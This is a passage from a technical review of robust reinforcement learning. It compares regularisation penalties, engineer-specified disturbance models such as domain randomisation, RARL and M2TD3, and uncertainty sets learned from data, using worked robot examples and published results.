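The theorem doesn't explain the obstacle result, because an obstacle removes movements that were possible in training. A simpler explanation is that an obstacle is less likely to block every route when a policy has learned several. Adding random noise to a fixed route doesn't have the same effect. In a navigation task, noise helped the standard policy get around a new obstacle but also pushed it into penalised areas, while the maximum entropy policy acted less randomly near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

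The test of reward robustness provides less evidence. Eysenbach and Levine scored policies on the worst-case reward $r-\log\pi$, and only maximum entropy learning did well. But the expected value of that reward is the maximum entropy objective, which none of the other methods had been trained to maximise.

Eysenbach and Levine note that someone still has to choose the entropy coefficient, that the set isn't always simple, and that the policies may not be robust over more standard sets, such as KL sets. They don't claim to have found the best robust method.

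### From a norm ball to a penalty

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) work in the opposite direction, starting from an uncertainty set and deriving the penalty that gives the same values.

Suppose the transitions are known, but the rewards in state $s$ may differ from their nominal values $r_0$ by any vector $x$ with length $\|x\|\le\alpha_r$. Write $\pi_s$ for the vector of action probabilities in that state. The expected reward is $\pi_s\cdot r_0+\pi_s\cdot x$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

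$$\pi_s\cdot x\;\ge\;-\|\pi_s\|\,\|x\|\;\ge\;-\alpha_r\|\pi_s\|$$

Both inequalities become equalities at $x=-\alpha_r\pi_s/\|\pi_s\|$, where the adversary cuts rewards most for the actions the agent uses most. Therefore

$$\min_{\|x\|\le\alpha_r}\pi_s\cdot(r_0+x)=\pi_s\cdot r_0-\alpha_r\|\pi_s\|$$

Since the adversary can do this separately in every state, the robust problem is an ordinary problem with the penalty $\alpha_r\|\pi_s\|$. The norm is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and $1/\sqrt n$ for one that picks $n$ actions equally often, so the penalty favours policies that mix actions. For the robot, which makes only one choice, always picking "forward" is best until $\alpha_r$ exceeds 1.8, the difference between the two rewards. At $\alpha_r=3$ the robot should pick it about 73% of the time, which raises the worst-case reward from 6.8 to 6.98.

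For transitions, the same argument applies to changes in the kernel, whose effect depends on the values of the next states. If the kernel in each state may change by a vector of length at most $\alpha_P$, the combined penalty is

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\|v\|\big)$$

where $\|v\|$ is the norm of the value function over all states. Derman and colleagues call the result a twice regularised MDP, because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. They describe Eysenbach and Levine's link between entropy and transitions as weak by comparison. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the extended version of their paper, lists the sets that correspond exactly to the entropy, KL and Tsallis penalties (the last uses another measure of randomness). All three contain uncertain rewards but only the nominal kernel.

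### Kernels that are not probability distributions

The ball around the nominal kernel places no other restriction on the change, so the new "probabilities" needn't add up to 1. In the robot example with $\alpha_P=0.1$, the worst member of the ball gives landing spots A, B and C probabilities of about 0.82, 0.04 and 0 after "forward". These add up to only about 0.86, and the value of "forward" falls from 9.8 to 8.52. The penalty from this ball stays positive even when all states have the same positive value, as does the published penalty of the Uncertainty Set Regularizer.

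Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, call this assumption unrealistic and require the changes to add up to 0. This replaces $\|v\|$ with a measure of how much the values differ from each other:

$$\kappa(v)=\min_{\omega}\|v-\omega\mathbf{1}\|$$

For the robot, the value of "forward" then falls only to 9.05, and the worst kernel includes an 8% chance of a collapsed floor. Kumar and colleagues also propose ruling out next states that no action can reach in the nominal environment, since noise should not make impossible transitions possible. This excludes the collapsed floor, and the value of "forward" falls only to 9.66. The rule is sensible for a piece on a game board, but a designer who worries about unforeseen failures may need to keep some of the transitions it removes.

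The convergence proof for twice regularised problems also limits the radius. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 states, $\alpha_P$ must be below about 0.001. Derman and colleagues impose a second limit, whose meaning they call unclear. It equals the smallest transition probability from the state, so a single impossible transition reduces the permitted radius to 0.

### Low cost and a uniform penalty

The strongest practical argument for regularisation is that it needs little computation. On a grid of 25 cells, Derman and colleagues computed a robust plan in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for ordinary planning and 118.6 seconds for a method that solved each minimisation separately. Kumar and colleagues show that planning with changes that add up to 0 also takes about as much computation as ordinary planning, up to logarithmic factors, so speed doesn't require allowing invalid kernels.

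The penalty takes little compute partly because it leaves out most of what could go wrong in a particular state. The norm $\|v\|$ is a single number for the whole task, so if the radii are the same everywhere, transition uncertainty has the same effect on the best policy as a larger radius for reward uncertainty. The penalty then doesn't make the agent more careful where a small change in the transitions would be especially harmful.

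The model-free algorithm in the extended paper has a further problem. It assumes an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, for which the penalty no longer depends on the policy. Its learning target is

$$r+\gamma\max_b q(s',b)-\alpha_r-\gamma\alpha_P\|v\|$$

When the radii are equal, the algorithm subtracts the same amount for every state and action. In a task that never ends, this leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, as does Roy and colleagues' relaxed penalty.

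The deep-learning tests used equal radii of 0.0001 on three tasks: CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill). The researchers trained agents in the nominal environment, then changed physical properties such as gravity, sometimes in the middle of an episode. The regularised algorithm did about as well as a conventional robust one. Both usually did better than ordinary learning, but neither beat it when the pole's mass changed in CartPole.

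Robustness over the set can't explain these gains. The agent earns 1 per step in CartPole and loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal in the other two tasks. Subtracting a constant from each step's reward doesn't change the best policy in any of the three, provided the constant is below 1 in CartPole. The benefit must therefore come from the penalty's effect on learning. On MountainCar, the regularised algorithm outperformed both others even in the unchanged environment. The results support the penalty as a training aid, but they don't show that the implied set covers the changes made in the tests.

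### A set without a judgement about disturbances

Designers can use any of these penalties without thinking about disturbances, which is both their attraction and the main objection to them. One designer may worry about slippery floors and another about weak motors, but if they use the same penalty and coefficient in the same training environment, they get the same protection. With maximum entropy learning, the set also depends on the trained policy, so the designer can't inspect it before training.

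The designer can adjust the penalty, but the adjustment depends on knowledge of the task, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Brekelmans and colleagues allow any reference policy, and twice regularised problems allow a separate radius for each state. A designer who knows that a ramp is slippery, for example, could raise the radius there.

Another reply is that the protection takes almost no extra effort, so a designer can keep it and add a set chosen for other reasons. In *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Mai and Jaillet (2021) argue that entropy-regularised policies remain sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, so they keep the entropy term and also take the worst case over an explicit set of transition kernels. If the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, the agent still picks each action with probability proportional to an exponential of its value,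 now its worst-case value. This makes the two methods easy to combine, but the designer again has to choose an uncertainty set for the transitions.

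## The case for disturbance models written by people who know the task

General methods make little use of what a designer knows about the task, and supporters of task-specific disturbance models think this is a waste. Someone who builds a walking robot can weigh it, look up the tolerances of its motors and find out which floors it will cross. An uncertainty set built from those facts leaves out environments that can't occur, so the policy doesn't give up return to guard against them.

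In the robot example, such knowledge can change which route the robot should take. Suppose an engineer knows that the floor on the "forward" route is old and may collapse with probability up to 0.3, while the other route is solid concrete. The worst-case value of "forward" is then 6.8, so the robot should take the other route, which is still worth 8. A total variation set of the same size is more pessimistic because it allows a collapse on both routes, but a robot that plans with it chooses the old floor.

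*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) remarks that practitioners tend to know their domain well and can use that knowledge when they choose the uncertainty set. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. A factory may need one controller for many robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors, or a controller for a single arm that changes slowly as it ages. In both cases, engineers know the cause of the variation before training starts.

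### Domain randomisation

The most direct way to use this knowledge is domain randomisation. An engineer lists the parameters that might differ in deployment and gives each one a range. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a value for each parameter, and an ordinary algorithm trains a single policy on all the episodes. Write $\omega$ for the parameters, $\Omega$ for their ranges and $J_\omega(\pi)$ for the policy's expected return at $\omega$. With uniform draws, domain randomisation solves

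$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{U}(\Omega)}\big[J_\omega(\pi)\big]$$

whereas the robust problem over the same ranges is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\omega\in\Omega}\;J_\omega(\pi)$$

Domain randomisation and worst-case training can favour different routes. If the old floor's probability of collapse is uniform between 0 and 0.3, it averages 0.15 and "forward" is worth 8.3 on average. Domain randomisation picks "forward", while the worst-case policy takes the concrete route. The choice of range also determines how much weight each value gets in the average. Raising the upper limit from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the average value of "forward" to 7.8 and changes the robot's route, even though nobody has learned anything about how likely each value is. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues make a similar objection in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They point out that an average assumes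 a known distribution over the parameters, and they expect many policies trained this way to fail in a different environment.

Measurements can determine some ranges, but others are guesses. A narrow range may miss the deployment environment, while a wide one can prevent learning, as Zhang and colleagues found with their motor controller's gain. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) reports that heavy randomisation can destabilise training. One remedy it describes, Automatic Domain Randomization, makes the simulated environments harder as the policy improves. This removes the need to tune the ranges by hand, but someone still has to decide which parameters to include.

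Domain randomisation has also worked on a physical robot, the Unitree A1, where it produced a better walking policy than Zhang and colleagues' general set. The randomised factors included sensor delay, a good example of what an engineer can contribute. Da and colleagues point out that most simulators carry out an action instantly, while real mechanical parts respond late.

By 2025, according to Da and colleagues, researchers were randomising not only masses and friction but also what the robot observes, including textures, lighting, and the position and field of view of its cameras. Some researchers also combine named parameters with general methods, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did with gravity in 2026.

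### Forces at chosen points on the body

Pinto and colleagues call it infeasible to consider every way in which a simulator may differ from the real world, so they represent the differences as extra forces rather than as a list of parameters. High friction, for example, acts like a force opposing motion at the contact points. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains an adversary to apply such forces.

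People use their knowledge of the task when they decide what the adversary can do. The simplest design gives it the same actions as the agent, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a driving instructor and a student fighting over a car with dual controls. They prefer to direct the adversary at the agent's weak points and give it "super-powers", meaning ways of affecting the robot or its surroundings that the agent lacks. For example, it could suddenly change mass or friction, although their experiments use only forces. Forces can still have effects that wrong actions can't, such as making a cart behave as if it were lighter or pushing a robot in mid-air.

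Training alternates between the two players:

1. The program holds the adversary fixed and runs episodes in which both players act at every step. It uses the rewards to improve the agent's policy, and repeats this for a set number of rounds.
2. It then holds the agent fixed, runs more episodes and improves the adversary's policy, with the agent's reward multiplied by −1 as the adversary's reward.
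3. It returns to the first step until training ends.

The adversary has to keep learning, because an agent trained against a fixed adversary could overfit to its behaviour. The maximum force the adversary can apply corresponds to the radius of the uncertainty set. When it is zero, RARL reduces to ordinary training. Very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can prevent the agent from ever doing the task.

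Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO, the ordinary algorithm that RARL uses for its updates. The table gives the return of the best policy from each group in the undisturbed environment.

| Simulated task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
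| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The methods' best policies were about equally good in three tasks, and RARL's was better in the other two. RARL's average over all 50 policies was higher in every task except the pendulum, where the methods were similar. RARL made bad training runs less likely, which matters in tasks where many runs fail.

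Pinto and colleagues then changed the mass of the pole or torso, and the friction in the tasks where it matters. RARL policies kept more of their reward, although the adversary had never altered mass or friction. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, they also did better under most combinations of the two changes. This supports the idea that pushes can substitute for factors that nobody listed. But the experiments don't include an adversary that pushes randomly chosen body parts, so it's unknown how much the choice of foot or torso contributed.

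A person can also watch this kind of adversary and judge whether its behaviour is plausible. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The agent could then keep the pole upright only by speeding up further, at the risk of running out of track. A push the other way would have been easier to correct, since the cart could have slowed down.

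### Three versions of the simulator

Mankowitz and colleagues return to named parameters but replace the average with a worst case. Their agent acts in one nominal simulator. For each transition, the program also works out which next state each of three versions of the simulator would produce, and it learns from the worst of them:

$$r+\gamma\min_{i\in\{1,2,3\}}Q(s'_i,a'_i)$$

Here $s'_i$ is the next state in version $i$ and $a'_i$ is the action the policy picks there. The versions differ in one physical quantity. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the pole is 0.5, 1.9 or 2.1 metres long. In the walking task, the robot's thighs are 0.225, 0.2375 or 0.25 metres long.

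The researchers added this target to MPO, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and tested it on nine simulated tasks with three new values of the quantity in each. The robust agent beat the ordinary one in all nine. In seven of them, every test value lay outside the training range. The walker's thighs, for example, were at least 0.35 metres long in the tests. The guarantee over the set can't explain the gains in those seven tasks, just as it couldn't explain the gains in Tessler and colleagues' tests with unseen masses.

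The robust agent sees three next states where the ordinary agent sees one, so Mankowitz and colleagues checked whether the extra data explained its advantage. In the two tasks they examined, three times as many training episodes didn't help the ordinary agent. Domain randomisation over the same three values did worse than the robust agent. Using the average of the three next-state values instead of the minimum improved on ordinary training in eight of the nine tasks but didn't outperform the minimum.

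Another experiment tested how much the accuracy of the engineer's list matters. In a pendulum swing-up task, the training values were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the test values were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. (The paper describes the quantity as a length in some places and a mass in others.) Performance improved as the researchers moved the largest training value towards the test values. The robust agent's performance dropped when the longest training pole, at 3.5 metres, exceeded the test poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres, although it still did much better than the ordinary agent.

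All three versions have plausible poles, but the learning target takes a separate minimum at each step. The policy is therefore trained for a pole that may be 0.5 metres long at one step and 2.1 metres at the next. Taking the minimums separately creates the product structure of a rectangular set, which brings back some of the impossible environments that the engineer's knowledge was supposed to exclude.

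### Searching a range for the worst value

Tanabe and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the parameters stay fixed during an episode. Their algorithm, M2TD3, gives the critic the parameters as an extra input:

$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\omega}\big[Q(s',\mu(s'),\omega)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy, and $r_\omega$ and $p_\omega$ are the reward and the kernel at $\omega$. The same $\omega$ appears on both sides, so a pole that is heavy now is still heavy at the next step. The policy does not receive $\omega$ as an input.

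M2TD3 searches a continuous range instead of comparing three values. It keeps five candidates for the worst $\omega$. At each policy update, it finds the candidate for which the critic predicts the lowest return, then adjusts the policy to raise that return while moving the candidate in the direction that lowers it. If two candidates get too close, or one is hardly ever the worst, M2TD3 replaces a candidate with a random value. Most training episodes use parameters near the current candidates, so the critic gets most of its data where the policy is weakest.

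A single candidate could get stuck. The policy would learn to cope with a heavy pole, for example, and then fail with a light one. On HalfCheetah, the worst friction value kept changing among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. In the pole-balancing task, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

The policy and the candidate change together because full alternation, the pattern behind RARL, may never settle. Tanabe and colleagues show this with a game in which the agent picks $x$ to maximise, and the adversary picks $y$ to minimise,

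$$y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$$

The solution is $x=y=0$. With $\alpha=3$, the agent's best reply is $x=1.5y$ and the adversary's is $y=-1.5x$. From $y=1$, the players move to $x=1.5$ and $y=-2.25$, then to $x\approx-3.4$ and $y\approx5.1$, getting further from the solution each round. Stopping each phase early reduces the problem, but each player still learns against an opponent that keeps changing.

The experiments cover 19 simulated tasks with one to three uncertain parameters each. The researchers divided each parameter's range into ten evenly spaced values and tested every combination. Each cell below gives the lowest average return at any setting, followed by the average over all settings. TD3 is the ordinary algorithm, trained at the simulator's default values.

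| Task and range | TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, pole mass 1–31 | 24 / 734 | 318 / 932 | 822 / 966 |
| Ant, torso mass 0.1–3 and one leg's mass 0.01–3 | 1,590 / 2,280 | 1,640 / 6,320 | 4,130 / 5,440 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1–4 | −340 / 2,790 | 3,190 / 5,930 | 3,140 / 3,890 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1–3 | 30 / 3,730 | 6,760 / 8,110 | 5,270 / 6,000 |

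M2TD3 had a better worst case than domain randomisation in 13 of the 19 tasks, and domain randomisation had a better average in 13, so each method mostly did better at what it optimises. The exceptions are failures of optimisation, because no policy can have a better worst case than the true solution of the robust problem. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that a worst case is harder to optimise than an average, and that the average is a good substitute when performance changes little over the range. Domain randomisation did better in both tasks with deliberately narrow ranges.

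The two HalfCheetah rows also suggest how much knowing the limits may help. Lowering the upper limit on friction from 4 to 3 raised the worst-case return from 3,140 to 5,270 for M2TD3, and more than doubled it for domain randomisation. Some of that gain comes from leaving the most difficult conditions out of the test, but an engineer who knows that friction will never exceed 3 doesn't need to plan for those conditions in deployment.

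### Narrowing the set during use

A range has to cover every robot and every site where the policy may be used, although each robot has only one mass and each floor only one friction coefficient. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, train a policy that narrows the range while it acts. In their example, a robot arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box takes only small pegs, and the farther one takes any size. After a few movements, the arm can work out how strongly its motors respond, but it has to try inserting the peg to learn its size. It should therefore adapt to its motor strength and choose the farther box when the peg might be large.

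At the start of an episode, the policy receives an uncertainty set, given as a centre and a width for each parameter. At every step, several neural networks estimate the parameters from the most recent transitions, and the mean and standard deviation of their estimates become the new centre and width. The policy takes the current set as an input along with the state. During training, the program samples parameters from the set, uses a critic to rank them by expected return, and improves the policy's average return over the worst fraction, such as the worst half.

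The width may not always measure the right kind of uncertainty. Each network learns by minimising squared error, so one that can't tell peg sizes apart learns to predict the average size. With enough training, all the networks could converge on that average, and the set would shrink even though the peg's size was still unknown.

The method still did well in simulation. Xie and colleagues gave each policy 20 new uncertainty sets, sampled 50 environments from each and recorded the lowest return. On peg insertion, their method averaged 83.4. Identification without the focus on bad cases scored 73.7, and a risk-averse policy that received the set but couldn't narrow it scored 70.6. A version of that policy trained on the full range of parameters, with no information about the particular set, scored 43.2. But on a four-legged robot, the differences were mostly within the margin of error.

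Identification can also correct an engineer's mistake about a range. When Xie and colleagues placed the true parameters outside the initial set, their policy's performance fell more slowly than the performance of risk-averse policies that couldn't update the set. The correction works only for parameters the engineer listed, since the networks have no output for any others.

### Unlisted factors and adjustable simulators

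The main objection to a list is that it doesn't protect against a factor nobody thought of. M2TD3's four-legged Ant tasks vary the mass of the torso and legs, so their worst case never includes a slippery floor. Including the wrong factor may help very little, as Queeney and colleagues found when they randomised one parameter in training and varied a different one in testing. RARL is less exposed to this problem because a push can have the same effect as many other disturbances, but pushes on the feet won't reproduce the effect of a camera fault.

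These methods also need more from the simulator than the general ones. RARL needs one that can apply a force to a chosen body part. Mankowitz and colleagues' method has to compute the next state from the same starting point in three versions of the simulator, and M2TD3 must be able to set any parameter value in the range. Xie and colleagues need the true parameters of every training environment to train their networks. Methods that use only nominal samples avoid these requirements. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that this can be an advantage when a simulator valid over the whole range is tedious to build.

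Supporters can reply that engineers don't have to get the list right the first time. If a robot falls on a wet floor, they can add low friction to the simulator and train again. They learn from the failure which factor to add and get a first idea of its range, whereas the user of a general set may learn only that the radius was too small. Mankowitz and colleagues' pendulum experiment offers some support, since performance improved when the training values moved closer to the conditions that had caused trouble.

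This reply works best where failures do little harm and are easy to diagnose. When a robot falls over in a laboratory, engineers can learn of a disturbance missing from their list with little damage, but other failures could destroy the robot or injure someone. Engineers also have to find the cause of the failure and be able to simulate it.

Each added uncertain parameter can also make the robust problem harder. On HalfCheetah, M2TD3's worst-case return was 3,140 with uncertain friction, 2,610 with torso mass also uncertain, and 930 with the mass of a thigh added. On Ant, a third uncertain mass reduced it from 4,130 to 100. Some of those combinations may be impossible for any single policy to handle, and engineers who keep extending the list will eventually have to decide which combinations a real robot could meet.

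## The case for learning the set from data

A designer can build the uncertainty set from recorded data instead of an engineer's list of factors and ranges. The designer estimates the transition kernel from the data, includes in the set every kernel that could plausibly have produced the same data, and takes the worst case over the set. Nobody has to name a disturbance, and the set is wider where data are scarcer.

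Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue for learning the set from data in fields such as medical care and agriculture, where experiments can be too expensive or slow and the learner has only a fixed dataset. The worst-case return is a high-confidence lower bound on the new policy's actual return, so if it is low, the people responsible can keep their current policy or collect more data.

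### Confidence regions

The standard construction starts from the observed frequencies $\bar p$ of the next states after each state and action. The set contains every distribution within an $L_1$ distance (twice the total variation distance) of $\psi$ from $\bar p$. The radius $\psi$ must be large enough that the set very probably contains the true distribution $p^\star$.

To find it, note that the $L_1$ distance is twice the largest gap in the probability of any group $G$ of next states:

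$$\|\bar p-p^\star\|_1=2\max_{G}\big(\bar p(G)-p^\star(G)\big)$$

For a single group chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, says that $n$ samples produce a gap above $\psi/2$ with probability at most $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$. With $S$ states there are $2^S$ groups, so the probability that any group has such a gap is at most $2^S e^{-n\psi^2/2}$. If the designer accepts a total error probability of $\delta$ over all $SA$ combinations of state and action, each combination can have $\delta/(SA)$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $\psi$ gives

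$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

With 10 states, 2 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is about 0.51 for 100 samples per state and action, and 0.05 for 10,000. With the larger radius, an adversary can move about a quarter of the probability. If the robot's landing spots A, B and C were part of a task this size, the worst-case value of "forward" would be about 7.3 with 100 samples and 9.5 with 10,000, compared with a nominal value of 9.8.

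The main criticism is that these sets are too large, mostly because of the factor $2^S$. With 1,000 states, 100 samples give a radius of about 3.8. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart, so the set contains every distribution and the data don't narrow it. Getting the radius back to 0.51 would take about 5,400 samples for each state-action pair.

Some knowledge of the task would make the set much smaller. Petrik and Russell show that if the designer knows how the states rank by value, only groups made up of the best few states matter. There are only $S$ of these, so $S$ replaces $2^S$ in the formula, and the radius in the 1,000-state example falls from 3.8 to 0.59. In their experiments they also shrink the standard sets by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. That rules out the collapsed floor by assumption, as Kumar and colleagues' rule about unreachable states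 did.

### Sets that need not contain the true kernel

A Bayesian designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over kernels, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Suppose the robot has tried "forward" 100 times and landed on A 90 times and on B 10 times. If the prior treats all distributions over the three spots as equally likely, the posterior mean gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, so a collapsed floor remains possible even though nobody has seen one.

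Petrik and Russell first use the posterior to build a credible region, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence region. They draw many kernels from the posterior, measure each one's distance from the mean, and pick the smallest radius that includes enough of them. They then argue that even this set is larger than necessary, because it gives a valid lower bound for every policy and every value function at once, while the designer will deploy only one policy and needs only one bound to hold.

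Their second method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), uses this fact. If the value function $v$ were known, a distribution $p$ would matter only through the expected value of the next state, $p^{\mathsf T}v$. RSVF calculates this number for every posterior sample and finds the level $g$ that only a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples fall below. The bound is safe if the set contains at least one distribution with $p^{\mathsf T}v\le g$, even if the true distribution is outside the set.

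The robot's 100 trials of "forward" give a lower bound of about 8.2 with the Hoeffding set, just over 9 with the credible region, and about 9.5 with RSVF. All three bounds are at 95% confidence for this one action and assume the values of the spots are known.

In a full task the value function isn't known beforehand, because it depends on the set. RSVF therefore alternates between the two:

1. For each state and action, the program builds the smallest $L_1$ ball that contains a sufficiently bad distribution for every value function on a list. It chooses the centre of the ball as well as the radius. With one value function on the list the radius can be 0, so that the "set" is a single pessimistic distribution.
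2. It solves the robust problem with these balls, which gives a new policy and a new value function.
3. If the balls already contain a sufficiently bad distribution for the new value function, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the new value function to the list and returns to the first step.

The loop may never end, in which case the program can fall back on credible regions wherever the check still fails.

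In the simplest test of RSVF, a single action leads to one of five states with known values. At 95% confidence, the return a method guarantees may exceed the true return in up to 5% of datasets. With Hoeffding sets and credible regions it never did, so those sets were larger than necessary. With RSVF it did in 5% of datasets, as intended. In two complete tasks, RSVF again gave tighter bounds than the other sets, but its guaranteed return never exceeded the true one, so it was still too cautious. The Bayesian methods also require someone to choose a prior, and the simplest test can't show what happens when that prior is wrong, because it drew the true environment from the same prior.

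### Actions that the data leave out

More data reduce ignorance only if they include the relevant actions. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an operator deciding when to replace a machine. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even years of records contain little about worn machines.

They build the set from estimates of action values instead of kernels. An existing method, SAC-N, trains $N$ value networks on the same data and uses the lowest estimate for each action, on the theory that the networks disagree most where data are thin. Chenreddy and Delage object that this takes many networks, often confuses ignorance with the environment's own randomness, and ignores how the values of different actions are related. Their method, ERSAC, collects sampled value estimates into a set $\mathcal U(s)$ for each state and evaluates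 the policy at the worst member:

$$\min_{q\in\,\mathcal U(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,q(a)$$

The shape of the set matters here as it does for kernels. Suppose one network estimates the values of the robot's two actions as 10 and 6, another estimates them as 6 and 10, and the policy picks each action half the time. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, which gives the policy a value of 6, although its value is 8 under both networks' estimates. A set that contains only the two estimates and mixtures of them gives 8. Chenreddy and Delage mainly use an ellipsoid fitted to the mean and covariance of the samples, and replace the separate networks with a single one that produces different estimates from different random inputs. They report better robustness and generalisation than ensemble methods on a benchmark where the data come from policies with different attitudes to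 risk.

The set can still be too small. The paper notes that without extra regularisation, training may make all the estimates agree, and the set then collapses to a point even when data are scarce. The same can happen with Xie and colleagues' identification networks when they can't distinguish peg sizes.

### Updating the set while the agent acts

All of these methods work from a fixed dataset. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) point out that Petrik and Russell also assume one unchanging environment. Their own algorithm, URBE, rebuilds the set as new observations arrive. It updates the posterior with the latest transitions, centres an $L_1$ ball on the new posterior mean and recalculates the robust values. It also estimates how uncertain those values are and adds a random multiple of this uncertainty when it compares actions, so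 the agent sometimes tries an action that looks poor but it knows little about.

The radius stays fixed because optimising it again after every update would take too much computation. A ball of fixed radius also has the benefit of always leaving some room for a change, whereas a confidence region shrinks towards a point as data accumulate.

The centre adapts slowly, however, because the posterior gives old and new observations equal weight. Suppose the robot has landed safely 1,000 times and the floor then collapses permanently. After 100 falls, the posterior mean for the chance of a collapse is still only about 9%. The exploration bonus doesn't solve this, since it depends mainly on how often the agent has tried an action in a given state.

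Derman and colleagues tested URBE on a small task in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.14 and the other actions give 1 or 0. They changed the chance of a reward of 1 several times, using values from 0.001 to 0.9. An agent with a fixed set covering all these possibilities always took the safe action, which they consider too cautious. URBE also collected more reward than a non-robust agent that explored in a similar way.

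The algorithm for larger tasks, DQN-URBE, is different and does not learn the set. In the pole-balancing task, for example, the set consists of 15 pole lengths drawn around the nominal length, and only the exploration bonus adapts. When the pole was lengthened partway through training, DQN-URBE recovered, but a robust agent without the bonus never fully did. This result supports continued exploration but is not evidence for learned sets.

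### Steering a learned simulator towards bad outcomes

A learned model can also generate the bad experiences on which the agent trains. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data through many small corrections. It generates whole trajectories, which avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts each step from its own earlier predictions.

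The aim is to maximise the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of trajectories, a quantity known as conditional value at risk. It equals a worst case:

$$\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb E\big[\xi(\tau)\,Z(\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi(\tau)\le\tfrac1\alpha,\;\;\mathbb E[\xi(\tau)]=1$$

Here $Z(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, and $\xi$ changes how likely each trajectory is. The uncertainty set contains every reweighting that makes no trajectory more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. For a single "forward" step with $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth of landings is half B and half A, with an average value of 9. The limit applies to the whole trajectory, so the adversary can't impose the worst case again at every step, as it can in a rectangular set. Like a KL set, this set excludes the collapsed floor at any size.

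The program generates such trajectories using a second network that predicts the return. At each correction, it shifts the states of the partly generated trajectory slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted return. This approximates an exponential weighting towards low returns, the same form as the worst case of a KL set. The published limit on the shift is meant to keep every trajectory within the factor $1/\alpha$, but it guarantees this only at the centre of each shifted step. Each correction includes Gaussian noise, so outcomes further out in the direction of the shift can exceed $1/\alpha$.

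Foffano and colleagues compared their method with the same generator without steering, domain randomisation, M2TD3, and several standard and risk-averse algorithms. In simulated control tasks with altered masses, friction, gravity or motor strength, it matched or outperformed the others in most cases, but its performance fell under some extreme changes. The researchers suspect that the generated trajectories, though difficult, remain plausible under the original dynamics, so the agent gets little training for very different environments.

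*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged and adds the worst case during deployment. The agent already has several learned transition models and a value function. Before each action, a planner simulates possible action sequences, shifts every predicted state a limited distance in the direction that lowers its value, and favours the actions that still do well. The uncertainty set is a version of Queeney and colleagues' transport set, centred on the learned model. The designer can change its radius at any time without retraining. However, the method needs extra computation before every action, and it has no formal guarantee because the planner uses the ordinary value function instead of a robust one.

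The pushes can lead to states where the learned models are wrong, so the planner cuts off an imagined sequence once the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Without this rule, robust planning did worse than the original policy on a simulated reaching task. With it, the planner lost less return than the original policy when physical parameters changed, on both the reaching task and a one-legged robot. Planning without the pushes gave a good part of the benefit on the reaching task, but often none on the one-legged robot. Scarce data cut this planner's search short, whereas they enlarge a confidence region.

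### Disturbances without physical names

Some robots learn directly from camera images. A world model compresses the images into a latent state, a long list of numbers without individual physical meanings, and predicts how that state will change. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slides a fried egg onto a plate. The egg may flip over, depending on its mass and the oil on the spatula, but neither appears in the model as a quantity that a designer could vary.

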